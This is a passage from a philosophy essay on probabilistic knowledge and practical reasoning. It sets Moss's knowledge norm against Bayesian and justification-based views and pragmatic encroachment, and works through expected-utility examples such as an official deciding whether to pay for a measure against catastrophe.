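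So Moss's argument differs from Paul's, but that doesn't make it wrong. Pettigrew leaves open whether the verdict about the doctor is correct. Many readers will find it hard to believe that a 98 percent cure rate gives a doctor no reason to treat her patient. But Moss's norms allow her to treat him on the basis of a weaker claim about the probability. Suppose the treatment is worth giving if it is more than 60 percent likely to work, and the cure rate is at least 75 percent in every reference class that matters. She may then know that the treatment is at least 75 percent likely to work, which is reason enough to give it. The norms would be a problem only if she could not rule out a relevant class with a cure rate below 60 percent, and then it is less obvious that she should treat him without further tests.

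### Is knowledge doing the work?

A more serious objection is that Moss is wrong about the problem with credences taken straight from statistics. Pettigrew agrees that they are not knowledge, but he thinks they are not justified either. Suppose you know that Charlie and Craig are identical twins and that you cannot tell them apart. You see Craig in the supermarket and believe he is Craig. You do not know this, and you are not justified in believing it, because you are aware that he might be Charlie. In general, Pettigrew says, a belief is unjustified if you are aware of an alternative, aware that it is relevant, and unable to rule it out. The traveller among the fake barns may be justified only because he does not know there are façades in the area, and he stops being justified once he finds out.

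The would-be parent knows that parents differ, and that the differences might matter in her case. So if she copies the figures for all parents, her credences are unjustified. She cannot use credences as a reason if she ought not to have them, so we can say what is wrong with hers without mentioning knowledge.

This seems right about most of Moss's examples. To separate the two explanations, we need cases in which someone has no way of knowing that an important reference class exists. Suppose the doctor's patient has an undiscovered gene, and only 40 percent of people with this gene recover after the treatment. The doctor's credence of 0.98 may be justified, but it is probably not knowledge. If we think she acted as she should, justification seems to be what matters. A defender of Moss could reply that she broke the norm but has an excellent excuse.

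Pettigrew also thinks that the would-be parent can do better than to copy the figures for all parents. Suppose she is moderately anxious and has good reason to think that this is the only thing about her that affects how much she would value being a parent. She does not know how parenthood turns out for anxious people, but she can have justified credences about that too. Suppose she is 50 percent confident that the figures for anxious parents are the same as for everyone, and 50 percent confident that 50 percent of them value parenthood at −12, 40 percent at 3 and 10 percent at 10. Averaging these gives her credences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, with an expected utility of −2.3. (These numbers are invented, since Pettigrew describes the method without working it through.)

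She has not ruled out any reference class, but she has taken her uncertainty about the classes into account. Pettigrew thinks we should expect this of people who deal in probabilities. Many Bayesians hold that nothing possible gets a credence of zero. If they are right and "ruling out" a reference class means giving it zero credence, a person could never rule one out. Moss could reply that ruling out an alternative requires less, since people know where they parked without being certain that nobody has moved the car. But Moss would still have to explain why someone who has weighed all the alternatives they can think of should ignore the result.

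### Does the norm ask too much?

In 2020, Moss answered critics of her book in two symposia. In one she replied to Edgington, Pavese, and Campbell-Moore and Konek, and in the other she published *Reply to MacFarlane and Greco* (2020). She did not reply to Pettigrew in either, but he imagines what she might say to him.

She might say that the would-be parent's averaged credences are justified but are not knowledge. The would-be parent has considered the features that she thinks affect how much she would value being a parent, but on this view knowledge requires her to consider the features that actually affect it. Pettigrew answers that this standard is too demanding. Under it, if a great deal depended on whether it rained in the next ten minutes, he would never know that rain is at least 50 percent likely, because he does not know everything that contributes to that likelihood, and hardly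 anyone could.

A defender of Moss can deny that knowing a probability takes so much. You can know the time from a reliable watch without knowing how watches work, and perhaps you can know from a reliable forecast that rain is at least 50 percent likely without knowing any meteorology. This reply is harder to defend for events that have no reliable forecast. People may know only that the probability of such an event lies in a very wide range, and many acts might then be permissible.

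Pettigrew also considers, but does not accept, the reply that probabilistic knowledge is an ideal. Philosophers often say that we should believe only what is true, without blaming everyone who has a false belief. Moss could likewise say that people should act only on probabilistic knowledge, although they will often fail through no fault of their own. Pettigrew objects that if you know that it will rain, you could not have a better attitude to that fact. But if you know that rain is at least 50 percent likely, and it is in fact going to rain, it would be better to believe that rain is certain.

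Suppose you justifiably believe, but do not know, that rain is at least 50 percent likely. You could look for evidence that would turn this belief into knowledge, or for evidence that would leave you justifiably believing, but not knowing, that rain is at least 90 percent likely. Pettigrew thinks it is not obvious that you should prefer the first kind of evidence. If an umbrella is worth carrying only when rain is more than 70 percent likely, a justified belief that rain is at least 90 percent likely will help you decide whether to carry one, but knowing that it is at least 50 percent likely will not.

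This is a good reason not to pursue knowledge at the expense of everything else, but I am less sure that it counts against the norm. A justified belief about which street a restaurant is on is more useful than knowledge that it is somewhere in the city, and this does not show that a knowledge norm for plain facts is wrong. A norm about what you may act on now does not have to cover what kind of evidence to look for next.

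### How different the permitted choices are

At the end of his paper, Pettigrew argues that Moss's norm may not change which choices are permissible. A set of probability functions represents the strongest thing you know. He thinks that in many cases, and certainly in cases like the adoption decision, the functions in this set are exactly the credence functions you would be justified in adopting. Orthodox decision theory requires you to maximise expected utility relative to your credences, but it does not specify which of the justified credences to have. So you may do anything that maximises expected utility on at least one function in the set, and Moss's norm for decisions permits the same choices if the liberal rule is correct.

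The argument assumes that your evidence permits a range of credences, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that a body of evidence supports only one credence in each claim. The argument is also hard to reconcile with what Pettigrew says about the anxious would-be parent. If her background evidence justifies particular credences about how anxious people fare, she may be justified in only a fairly narrow range of credences about herself, even though what she knows leaves open a much wider range. Orthodox decision theory would then permit fewer choices than Moss does.

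Even where Pettigrew is right about what a person may do, the theories can still differ about someone who has settled on a credence. Orthodox theory requires her to act on it, while Moss's norm with a liberal rule does not. The norm for reasons forbids her to cite the credence as a reason unless it is knowledge.

### What the official may rely on

Suppose the official's adviser arrived at 20 percent by looking at how often dangerous new technologies have led to disasters. She cannot rule out that a narrower class, such as technologies under close government supervision, would give 5 percent, or that another would give 40 percent. On Moss's view, she does not know that a catastrophe is 20 percent likely, so her credence of 0.2 cannot be her reason for paying for the measure.

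She may still know that a catastrophe is at least 4 percent likely. As before, the gain from the measure is 25*p* − 1 units, which is zero at 4 percent. To show that doing nothing would be a mistake, she needs to know that the probability is higher than that.

| Strongest thing she knows about *p* | Gain from the measure | What Moss's norm permits |
|---|---|---|
| It is 20 percent | 4 | Only the measure |
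| It is between 5 and 40 percent | 0.25 to 9 | Only the measure |
| It is between 1 and 40 percent | −0.75 to 9 | Depends on the rule for imprecise credences |

If she knows that the probability is between 5 and 40 percent, not knowing the exact figure makes no difference to what she should do. She should take the measure, and she can tell parliament that a catastrophe is at least 5 percent likely. She should not say that it is 20 percent likely, even if that is her best guess.

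Her position is worse if she can rule out only probabilities below 1 percent and above 40 percent. Suppose that everything she knows supports a probability of 20 percent, although she does not know that it does. Hawthorne and Stanley would say that taking the measure is rational but that she must be careful about how she defends it. Moss's norm, combined with a liberal rule, permits her not to take the measure, even though her credence is 0.2, her evidence supports that credence, and at 20 percent the expected gain from acting is 4 units.

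## Third position: rational credences are enough

People who hold the third position think the official should take whichever option has the greatest expected utility given her credence, as long as that credence is rational. If Moss's norm can permit her to skip a measure that her evidence favours, they would say this is because the norm demands knowledge, which good decisions do not need.

### The Bayesian argument

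Hawthorne and Stanley describe and reject a standard picture of rational action, on which knowledge is neither sufficient nor necessary for acting rationally. On this picture, you can know something and still be too unsure of it to act on it, and a high enough credence can make an act rational even if you do not know.

Schwarz gives two everyday examples in *Should one act only upon what one knows?* Mary is looking for Fred in the park. She sees his friend Ted some way off to the left and turns left, since Fred is often there with Ted. Alexandre has been waiting in a café for Veronique for several hours. He doubts she will come, but thinks it is worth waiting a little longer. Neither knows how things will turn out, yet both act rationally, and Schwarz would not blame them if they were wrong.

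Expected utility already takes Alexandre's doubt into account. Suppose seeing Veronique is worth 10 units to him and another half hour in the café is worth −1. Waiting is worthwhile if she is more than 10 percent likely to come in that time. If his credence is 0.15, he gains half a unit on average by waiting, and this figure includes the 85 percent chance that he waits for nothing. If we then tell him not to wait because he isn't sure enough, we seem to be counting the same uncertainty twice.

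The official's gain from the measure is 25*p* − 1 units, which is 4 units at a credence of 0.2. If she finds out that her credence is knowledge, the gain is still 4 units, because knowing that a catastrophe is 20 percent likely leaves *p* at 0.2. Knowing a plain fact, however, can change the probabilities. If she came to know that there would be a catastrophe without the measure, *p* would rise to 1 and the gain to 24 units.

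She is also weighing the outcomes if she does nothing. If she refuses to pay for the measure because nobody knows the probability, she makes the choice that would be rational for someone with a credence below 4 percent. Hawthorne and Stanley would let her cite the facts behind an estimate, but she still has to decide how much those facts matter compared with the cost of the measure, and Bayesians use credences to do this.

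A defender of the knowledge norm might say that people who act on a credence at least know what their credence is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this defence covers every case. Someone may have a credence of 0.7 in rain without being able to tell that it is 0.7. That credence may be enough for him to act as though rain is more likely than not, even if he never forms the belief that it is.

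This is a strong argument that you can work out which act is best given a credence without asking whether the credence is knowledge. It leaves open which credence to use, and people who accept the argument disagree about that.

### When the 20 percent is a guess

A strict subjectivist thinks any *coherent* credences are rational, meaning any that obey the rules of probability. For example, your credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose the official chose her 20 percent arbitrarily. As long as her credence that there will be no catastrophe is 80 percent, the strict subjectivist thinks she should take the measure. If a colleague with the same evidence guesses 2 percent, his expected loss from taking the measure is half a unit, so the strict subjectivist thinks he should do nothing and that both of them are rational.

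Others think that the evidence must support the credence. If the official's evidence supports 2 percent, she should not take the measure, whatever she guessed. If it supports 20 percent and her guess matches, the measure is the right choice, but she deserves no more credit for it than a student who guesses the right answer in an exam. Her evidence may also be too limited to support a single number, in which case she needs a rule for imprecise credences.

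The second version is more plausible. Hawthorne and Stanley describe a man so paranoid that he believes his hands are dirty even after he has washed them. He knows he is paranoid and forces himself to ignore the belief. They think it is crucial that he knows the belief is not knowledge. But his lack of good evidence that his hands are dirty also explains why he should ignore the belief, and this explanation doesn't mention knowledge. Strict subjectivists cannot give it. On their view, if the man's credence is high and fits with his other credences, he should wash his hands again.

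Strict subjectivists also have trouble with absurd bets. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine someone who is certain that she feels cold and is offered a contract under which she gets a cent if she does and ten children die if she does not. If her credence is 1, expected utility favours accepting. They use the case to show that their view is not the only one that recommends such bets. But the case is a problem only for people who allow a credence of 1. If the evidence never justifies complete certainty about such matters, her credence should be slightly below 1 and she should refuse. Hawthorne and Stanley cannot give this answer, because they assign a probability of 1 to whatever a person knows.

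### Acting well on what you do not know

Someone with a justified credence may still lack knowledge. Most of the debate over whether that matters concerns outright beliefs in plain facts. Jessica Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, describes a woman who leaves her office at noon to meet her partner for lunch at one. She has checked the timetable online and believes that there is an express train at 12.20. But a hacker has replaced all the current timetables with last season's, and both list a 12.20 express. Her belief is justified and true, but it is not knowledge because she is right by luck, which makes this a *Gettier case*. Brown thinks it is entirely appropriate for her to rely on the belief. If her partner hears about the hacker, he will not complain that she should have left earlier because she didn't know about the train.

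*On Treating Something as a Reason for Action* (Littlejohn 2009) retells a similar example from Ram Neta. Aliens have replaced most of the people around you with emotionless doubles, but not your partner, who loves you. You spend your money on flowers for your partner instead of beer for yourself. You do not know that your partner loves you, since you could easily have been living with a double, but it does not seem wrong to buy the flowers on the grounds that your partner loves you.

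These philosophers draw different conclusions. Neta thinks you may treat a claim as a reason if you justifiably believe that you know it. Brown thinks the standard varies with context, sometimes requiring less than knowledge and sometimes more. In *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* (2009), Littlejohn requires justified *true* belief. He rejects Neta's principle because of cases like this one. Suppose you ought to leave a room, but you justifiably believe that you know you ought to stay. Under Neta's principle, you may treat "I ought to stay" as a reason for what you do next. Littlejohn finds it absurd that treating it as a reason could be permissible when staying is not.

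A person may not need even justified belief to act on a probability. Gao, in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, points out that scientists properly rely on theories they believe to be false, because the theories are close enough to the truth for their purposes. The official might use 20 percent in the same way, as a working figure she does not expect to be exactly right.

Brown's cases are quite easy to adapt to probabilities. Suppose the official takes the figure of 20 percent from a respected forecasting group's website, where a hacker has replaced this year's forecast with last year's, and both forecasts happen to give 20 percent. Her credence is justified, and she would have had the same one without the hacker. It is probably not knowledge, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong by acting on it. Littlejohn's requirement of truth is harder to apply to credences.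 A credence of 0.2 is not false just because no catastrophe happens, and people who reject Moss's view may doubt that a credence can be true or false at all. For credences, then, the third position has to rely on justification alone.

### Is there anything to excuse?

Hawthorne and Stanley reply that people in these cases break the norm but have an excuse. If you have every reason to think that you know something, we can hardly blame you for treating it as a reason. They do not claim that a more important rule overrides the norm, because their norm covers action in general and there is no more general kind of norm to override it. They compare someone fighting off an axe-murderer, who understandably does not stop to sort out his inconsistent beliefs, though they are still inconsistent.

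This reply fits another of Brown's cases less well. Her partner stops at the supermarket for beer but does not buy potatoes, although he has seen a shopping list at home with potatoes on it. The list was a fake that the children had made for fun, but the household really is out of potatoes, so he had a justified true belief that was not knowledge. It would be ridiculous for him to defend himself by saying that he did not *know* they were out. An excuse can explain why we do not blame someone for relying on a belief, but here Brown blames him for failing to rely on one. Hawthorne and Stanley would do better to say that he knew there was a list with potatoes on it, and that this was reason enough to buy some. They could say the same about the woman with the train, who knew what the website said.

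The traveller among the fake barns is a good test of the idea of an excuse. Suppose he is driving with his son and has not heard about the façades. When it starts to hail, he drives to the real barn for shelter. If he had driven to a façade, we would naturally call his mistake excusable. But he had good grounds for thinking the building was a barn, it was one, and it kept them both dry, so it is hard to see what he did that needs excusing.

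In a similar case from Littlejohn, Audrey repays a ten-dollar debt to Cooper while they are passing through an area full of counterfeit money. Her notes are genuine, and neither of them knows about the counterfeits. Littlejohn sees why it is wrong to act on a false or careless belief, but he sees nothing wrong with acting on a true and reasonable one. He imagines an observer who knows that the notes are real and that Audrey does not know she is repaying the debt. This observer would not advise her against assuming that the debt will be repaid. An observer who knew only that the area was full of counterfeits might well advise her against it, because that observer would have reason to doubt that the notes are real.

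A knowledge theorist can say that the father does know that it is a barn. Philosophers disagree about these cases, and Littlejohn mentions that Hawthorne himself, in a paper with Tamar Gendler, doubts that they are clear cases of justified true belief without knowledge. The theorist can also say that the father's reasoning could just as easily have led him to a façade. This is true, but it shows only that he was lucky to find shelter, not that he did something that needs an excuse.

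Hannah, who remarries while her missing husband Mordechai is still alive, is a better case for the knowledge theorist. Hawthorne and Stanley think that her justified belief does not even excuse her, and they can explain why she is worse off than the father. Like the doctor with the needle, she may know that she does not know her husband is dead. She presumably realises that nobody has confirmed his death, whereas the father has no idea that he is missing anything.

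However, her belief is also false, so on Littlejohn's principle she should not have acted on it either. The case counts against the view that justification is enough for treating a plain fact as a reason, but it does not show that someone with a justified true belief needs anything more.

A Bayesian can also explain what Hannah might have done wrong. Suppose that remarrying gains her 10 units of value if Mordechai is dead and loses her 100 if he is alive. She should remarry only if her credence that he is dead is above 100/110, or about 91 percent. At 95 percent, she gains 4.5 units on average, and at 90 percent she loses 1. If she remarried at 90 percent because she took his death for granted, she ignored a 10 percent chance that he was alive, which was high enough to make remarrying the wrong choice.

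If Hannah was 95 percent confident that Mordechai was dead, the Bayesian has to say that she did the right thing, though Mordechai may still complain. But Hawthorne and Stanley have the same difficulty, because they allow known likelihoods as reasons, and Hannah may well have known that he was *very likely* dead. If his complaint is still fair, the reason may have more to do with marriage than with knowledge, since a promise that lasts until death perhaps still binds a wife whose husband is only very likely dead.

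The knowledge theorist can therefore explain our reaction to Hannah but has no convincing account of what the father needs an excuse for. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Littlejohn himself has changed sides and, as Gao notes, now defends a knowledge norm. In *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology* (2018) he identifies justified belief with knowledge, so two people can reason in the same way from the same appearances and only one of them end up with a justified belief. He would presumably now say that Audrey's belief was rational but not justified. Brown herself is cautious in *Knowledge and practical reason*, where she points out that we can assess the person, her character, her belief, her reasoning or her action. When someone seems to have done nothing wrong, it is not always clear which of these we are judging.

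### Jackson on belief and credence

If credences can guide action, outright beliefs may seem unnecessary. Mark Kaplan argues that beliefs are superfluous if they support the same acts as our credences, and that if they support different acts, we should trust our credences, which represent the evidence more accurately. Elizabeth Jackson (2019), in *Belief and Credence*, replies that beliefs save effort. She holds *belief-credence dualism*, the view that people have both attitudes and neither is just a form of the other.

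When you rely on a belief, you ignore the possibility that it is false. Jackson borrows an example from Ross and Schroeder about Renzo, who has to decide which train to take to return a DVD. Renzo considers whether the cheaper train stops where he needs to get off, but not whether he might be mugged or the train might crash. If he considered every such possibility, he would never get to the shop. When you rely on a credence, you keep in mind that the claim could be true or false, which is more accurate but takes more work. Jackson compares belief to a roller, which you can use to paint most of a wall, and credence to a small brush, which you need around the door, where mistakes matter more.

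She thinks we should therefore rely on our beliefs when little is at stake and on our credences when a lot is. Sarah, making lunch for her nephew with the peanut allergy, can still believe that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, and her belief is as justified as before. But she should now consult her credence, which is high but below 1, and give him the tuna. Jackson says the same about knowledge. In an example of Brown's, a surgeon knows that the diseased kidney is the left one, but she still checks the notes before she operates. We do not have to say that she loses this knowledge when the stakes rise.

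This explains our reactions to such cases without pragmatic encroachment. Jackson thinks that when we judge that Sarah should not believe that the sandwich is almond butter, we are confusing having a belief with relying on it. Ross and Schroeder also think that we have both beliefs and credences, but conclude that high stakes can make it unjustified to hold a belief consciously in mind. Jackson replies that people often have a justified belief in mind and still properly decline to act on it. Someone who is quite sure that she was born in England may refuse a bet that pays ten dollars if she was and leads to thirty years of torture if she was not. Jackson has to give up the other half of Hawthorne and Stanley's principle, that knowing a relevant claim is enough to make it a proper reason, but the surgeon case suggests that this is a small loss.

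The official may need both attitudes. Suppose she believes outright that there will be no catastrophe, and her credence in this is 0.95. She will not pay for the measure if she relies on the belief, but she will if she relies on the credence, since at a 5 percent probability of catastrophe her expected gain from paying is 0.25 units. Because the possible loss is 50 units, Jackson would tell her to rely on the credence.

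Jackson says less about what the official should do if her credence is poorly grounded. Jackson presents dualism as a description of the mind and stays neutral on how a person's beliefs and credences ought to fit together. Relying on a credence is more accurate only if the credence reflects the evidence. Suppose the official's evidence supports a probability of 1 percent, but she has guessed 20 percent. If she relied on her belief that there will be no catastrophe, she would do nothing, which is the better choice, since at 1 percent she would lose 0.75 units by paying. If she switches to her credence because the stakes are high, she will pay. So Jackson needs to add that the credence must be justified.

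### "You had no idea how likely that was"

Suppose the official pays for the measure at a credence of 0.2, and a critic tells her, "You had no idea how likely that was." A strict subjectivist cannot treat this as a criticism, because the official's credences were coherent. Someone who requires justified credences can usually identify a fault the critic might have in mind. If the official only guessed 0.2, the fault is that nothing supported it.

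She might also be at fault for not finding out more. Suppose a study would have raised her credence to 38 percent or lowered it to 2 percent, and she thought each result equally likely. If she acts at once, she gains 4 units on average. If she waits, she will take the measure after the first result, gaining 8.5 units on average, and do nothing after the second. Her overall average is then 4.25 units, so the study is worth having if it costs less than 0.25 units. If her credence were so well supported that the study could only move it to 19 or 21 percent, she would take the measure either way and the study would be worth nothing. So two people with the same credence can have different reasons to investigate, and a Bayesian can criticise one of them for acting too soon without using the concept of knowledge.

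Brown gives another reason not to read too much into the critic's words. We criticise people for not knowing something, but also for not being certain of it. If you give Sarah the biggest portion of stew, Alison may object that Sarah isn't training for a marathon, but her objection doesn't show that only people training for a marathon may have the biggest portion.

But the criticism sometimes seems to have some force even when nobody has guessed or neglected a study. Suppose two officials both have a justified credence of 0.2 that a catastrophe will occur. One bases it on a long record of similar cases. The other has only a few weak pieces of evidence, which on balance support 20 percent, and no time to get more. On the third position, both should take the measure, and their decisions are equally good. Yet the critic could accuse only the second official of having no idea how likely a catastrophe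 was.

Defenders of the third position can reply that this is true but not a criticism, because she did the best she could with her evidence. That is plausible, although Hawthorne and Stanley would object that accepting it means giving up an ordinary way of judging one another. If she also presented the 20 percent as well established, she was wrong to say so, but that would not make the measure the wrong choice.

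## Whether high stakes make a probability harder to know

"You had no idea how likely that was" sounds like a serious criticism of someone who was deciding about a catastrophe, but a petty one if they were only deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Perhaps knowing something takes more evidence when more is at stake. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly for plain facts, and it works quite differently for probabilities.

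### Why stakes matter for plain facts

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that if you know a claim, it is rational for you to act as if it is true. Ross and Schroeder define acting as if a claim is true as doing what would be best on the supposition that it is true. Under Hawthorne and Stanley's norm, you should not use a claim you don't know. Fantl and McGrath's principle gives us a way to show that you don't know a claim, because it implies that you don't if it would be irrational to act as if the claim is true.

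Suppose the official's evidence makes it 98 percent likely that there will be no catastrophe even if she does nothing. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 50 units, her break-even probability is 4 percent, so she may rely on "there will be no catastrophe" if she is more than 96 percent confident of it, which she is. If the loss would be 500 units, the break-even probability falls to 1/(0.5 × 500), or 0.4 percent, so she must be more than 99.6 percent confident. At 98 percent, skipping the measure would leave her 4 units worse off on average than taking it. By the principle, she then does not know that there will be no catastrophe, although on the same evidence she might have known it if the loss had been 50 units.

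This is an argument for pragmatic encroachment, and anyone who accepts the principle will find it hard to resist. Jackson would reject the principle, because Brown's surgeon knows which kidney is diseased but still ought to check the notes.

Fantl and McGrath's basic idea in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* is that you can rely on what you know. Comparing what is best overall with what is best on a supposition is only one semi-technical way of spelling this out. So we should ask what relying on "a catastrophe is 20 percent likely" would involve. Presumably the official would put 0.2 into her calculation and ignore the possibility that another number was right.

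### Relying on "20 percent likely"

Suppose the official is unsure whether her evidence supports a probability of 20 percent or 1 percent. If it supports 20 percent, she gains 4 units by taking the measure. If it supports 1 percent, she loses 0.75 units. If *x* is her confidence in the higher figure, taking the measure is worthwhile when 4*x* is more than 0.75(1 − *x*), so *x* must be above about 16 percent. She can therefore act as if a catastrophe is 20 percent likely even when she thinks that figure is probably wrong. The table shows the same calculation for other losses.

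| Loss from a catastrophe | Confidence needed to rely on "no catastrophe" | Confidence needed to rely on "20 percent likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 47% |
| 50 | 96% | 16% |
| 500 | 99.6% | None, since the measure is worth taking at 1 percent too |

A worse catastrophe makes it harder to rely on the plain claim "no catastrophe" and easier to rely on the probability, because the official would act differently on each. If "no catastrophe" is wrong, she has left people unprotected, whereas if "20 percent likely" is too high, she has wasted the money spent on the measure.

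A low estimate, like the plain claim, becomes harder to rely on as the possible loss grows. Suppose she is considering whether to rely on "a catastrophe is 0.1 percent likely", and the alternative is 20 percent. When the loss is 50, she must be more than 80 percent confident in the low figure before she can skip the measure. When the loss is 500, she must be more than 98.5 percent confident. A high estimate becomes harder to rely on when the precaution is expensive. If the measure cost 4 units and the loss were 50, she would need to be 79 percent confident in the 20 percent estimate to rely on it.

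When she has more options, uncertainty about the probability can more easily change which one is best. Suppose she could also pay 5 units for a stronger measure that removes the risk completely. At 20 percent, the stronger measure is better, gaining 5 units against the cheaper measure's 4. But suppose she is only 70 percent confident that her evidence supports 20 percent, and otherwise thinks it supports 1 percent. The cheaper measure then gains 2.575 units on average and the stronger one gains 2.15. Acting as if a catastrophe is 20 percent likely would lead her to choose the wrong measure, so by Fantl and McGrath's principle she does not know that the probability is 20 percent. She may still know that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify the cheaper measure.

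None of this shows that she *knows* the probability is 20 percent when it is rational for her to rely on that figure. The principle only specifies when the stakes rule out knowledge, and someone who is 16 percent confident in a claim does not know it.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute in the 1950s. Fantl and McGrath's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2009) traces the idea behind encroachment to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He confined the point to acceptance, which he took to be voluntary in at least some cases, while Fantl and McGrath extend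 it to knowledge.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. A scientist who declares a batch of vaccine safe cannot set one standard of proof that suits every user, because a mistake would be worse if the vaccine were for children than if it were for animals. A probability is useful in both cases. In the same way, the adviser can give the official his 20 percent, and she can supply the losses, 50 units for a catastrophe and 1 unit for the measure.

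Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, gives a reason to think Jeffrey was right about credences. Hannah is driving home on a Friday and must deposit her pay by Saturday or risk losing her house. The queue at the bank is long, and she remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday. If she simply believes that it will be open tomorrow, she may drive on and lose the house. But a high credence that it will be open does not expose her to this danger, because it only weights the possible outcomes. If losing the house is bad enough, even a small chance that the bank will be closed gives her a reason to join the queue. Schroeder notes that most defenders of encroachment agree that stakes do not affect rational credences.

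Rudner had already considered a reply like Jeffrey's. He thought that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis is 20 percent probable has accepted a second hypothesis, about the probability of the first, and must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a credence of 0.2 differs from accepting a claim about one's credence, just as being in pain differs from accepting that one is in pain. This seems right about having a credence but less convincing about reporting one. Before the adviser writes "20 percent" in a briefing, he has to decide whether to recheck his data or ask a colleague to review the argument. It would be odd if he took no more care over this than over a forecast for the office picnic. So I think Rudner was right about the report, even if Jeffrey was right about the adviser's credence.

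Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) defends a more cautious version of Jeffrey's advice. Betz argues that scientists can hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. If the adviser cannot defend 20 percent, he can say that the probability is between 1 and 40 percent, or that he cannot rule out a catastrophe. Such claims are safe enough to accept without weighing the consequences of error.

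Katie Steele had described a difficulty for hedging a year earlier, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists often have to report their opinions on a scale that someone else chose, and it may be too crude to express them. Suppose the adviser thinks the probability is between 2 and 10 percent, but his form offers only "below 5 percent" and "5 to 25 percent". Neither box matches his opinion, so in choosing between them he can reasonably consider whether it would be worse to alarm the government or to reassure it.

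Betz could say that the form should have had a space for ranges, but the adviser would still have to decide where the range ends. A range so wide that it is certain to be right would be no use to the official. If he leaves out estimates below 1 percent to make the range more useful, he is judging that they are not worth her attention, and the size of the possible loss seems relevant to that judgment.

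### A higher bar for belief

Philosophers who accept encroachment disagree about how it works. Perhaps the simplest account is that when the stakes are higher, your evidence must make a claim more probable before you are justified in believing it. Schmidt (2023), in *Reasons, attenuators, and virtue*, compares this to American law, where criminal courts require a probability of guilt of roughly 0.9 to 0.95 and civil courts require no more than 0.5.

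Schmidt has two doubts about this account. First, we can't say how far the stakes raise the standard for justification until we know how much justification is enough when nothing is at stake, and it is hard to see what would settle that. Second, the account determines whether a belief is justified without comparing it with suspending judgment. The fact that conclusive evidence is about to arrive is a reason to suspend judgment, but that fact is not evidence for or against the claim.

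Ross and Schroeder discuss another account, proposed by Weatherson in 2005, on which the stakes affect whether you believe a claim at all. On his account, you believe a claim only if supposing it true would not change your preferences among the options that matter. When the loss is 50, an official with a credence of 0.98 in "no catastrophe" would skip the measure, and she would still skip it if she supposed the claim true. When the loss is 500, she would take the measure, but she would skip it if she supposed the claim true. So she no longer believes that there will be no catastrophe, and therefore no longer knows it, although her credence is still 0.98.

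Both accounts run into a problem with probabilities because they need a claim that the official can be more or less confident of. Hawthorne and Stanley can provide one, because for them "a catastrophe is 20 percent likely" is a claim about what her knowledge supports, and she might be 70 percent confident of it. On Moss's view, though, her credence of 0.2 is already her opinion about the catastrophe, so she has no obvious second degree of confidence that could fall short of a threshold.

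Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, now describes belief as taking something to be settled, except in special cases, such as when the stakes are high. This fits rough probabilities quite well, because the official can treat it as settled that the probability is above 4 percent while leaving the exact figure open.

Schroeder and Schmidt prefer to explain encroachment in terms of reasons for belief. Schroeder thinks the potential harm of being wrong is itself a reason against believing. Schmidt thinks it weakens the reasons the evidence provides, much as your reason to help a friend is weaker if his trouble is all his own fault. On both accounts, Hannah should suspend judgment about whether the bank will be open. But it is not clear what suspending judgment about a probability would involve for the official, since she still has to weigh the outcomes somehow. Perhaps she would have to take a wider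 range of probabilities seriously.

### The assumptions behind an estimate

Ross and Schroeder think that believing a claim involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true in one's reasoning, not just confidence above a moving threshold. This tendency can be overridden when the harm from a mistake is especially salient. We need such tendencies because nobody can consider every possibility. Ross and Schroeder point out that even Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought that people must treat some uncertain consequences as certain.

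Ross and Schroeder also apply this to estimates of probability. In their example, Rainer wants to know how likely it is to rain during a baseball game between the Los Angeles Dodgers and the Seattle Mariners, but he does not know which team is at home. He averages the chance of rain in the two cities. If the chance is 5 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in Seattle (Ross and Schroeder do not give figures), and each city is equally likely to host the game, he arrives at 20 percent. In doing so he treats it as true that the game will be in one of the two cities, although he cannot be completely certain of that.

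This shows how stakes might affect a probability without acting directly on the credence. The adviser's 20 percent rests on assumptions, such as that the tests of an AI system measured what they were meant to. It is sensible for him to make these assumptions when little is at stake. If a catastrophe depends on his figure, perhaps he should ask what would follow if the tests were faulty, and he may find that the probability could be 2 percent or 40 percent.

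Moss's claim that high stakes make more reference classes relevant works in a similar way. In a review of *Probabilistic Knowledge*, Easwaran explains that in some cases a legal or moral norm makes the extra possibilities relevant. If 90 percent of the birds that make a certain sound are yellow, you may know that the bird you hear is yellow. But if 90 percent of the spectators at a rodeo have not paid for their seats, you do not know that a particular spectator failed to pay, because morality requires you to consider that he may differ from the rest. In the abstract of *Moral Encroachment* (2018), Moss also complains that credences get too little attention in many accounts of how moral features affect knowledge.

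This appeal to stakes is surprising, because in 2013 Moss presented probabilistic knowledge as a way to avoid making knowledge depend on a person's interests. On that account, Barry could still know what he had known about Beth when the genie offered him the bet.

The two positions are compatible. The argument about Barry shows that we can explain one kind of case without interest relativity, but leaves open whether stakes affect knowledge in some other way. Still, the later view makes the earlier explanation less secure. If high stakes make new possibilities relevant, the genie's bet might too, since Barry could lose a great deal on it. He would then have to rule out, say, that the musician outside is one of the many who look like Beth from his window, and he might no longer know even that Beth is 80 percent likely to be there. Moss could reply that a large bet doesn't make a possibility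 relevant without a moral or legal norm. But that reply would not cover the case of someone deciding whether to become a parent, where Moss appeals to the importance of the decision itself.

### When the stakes change the credence

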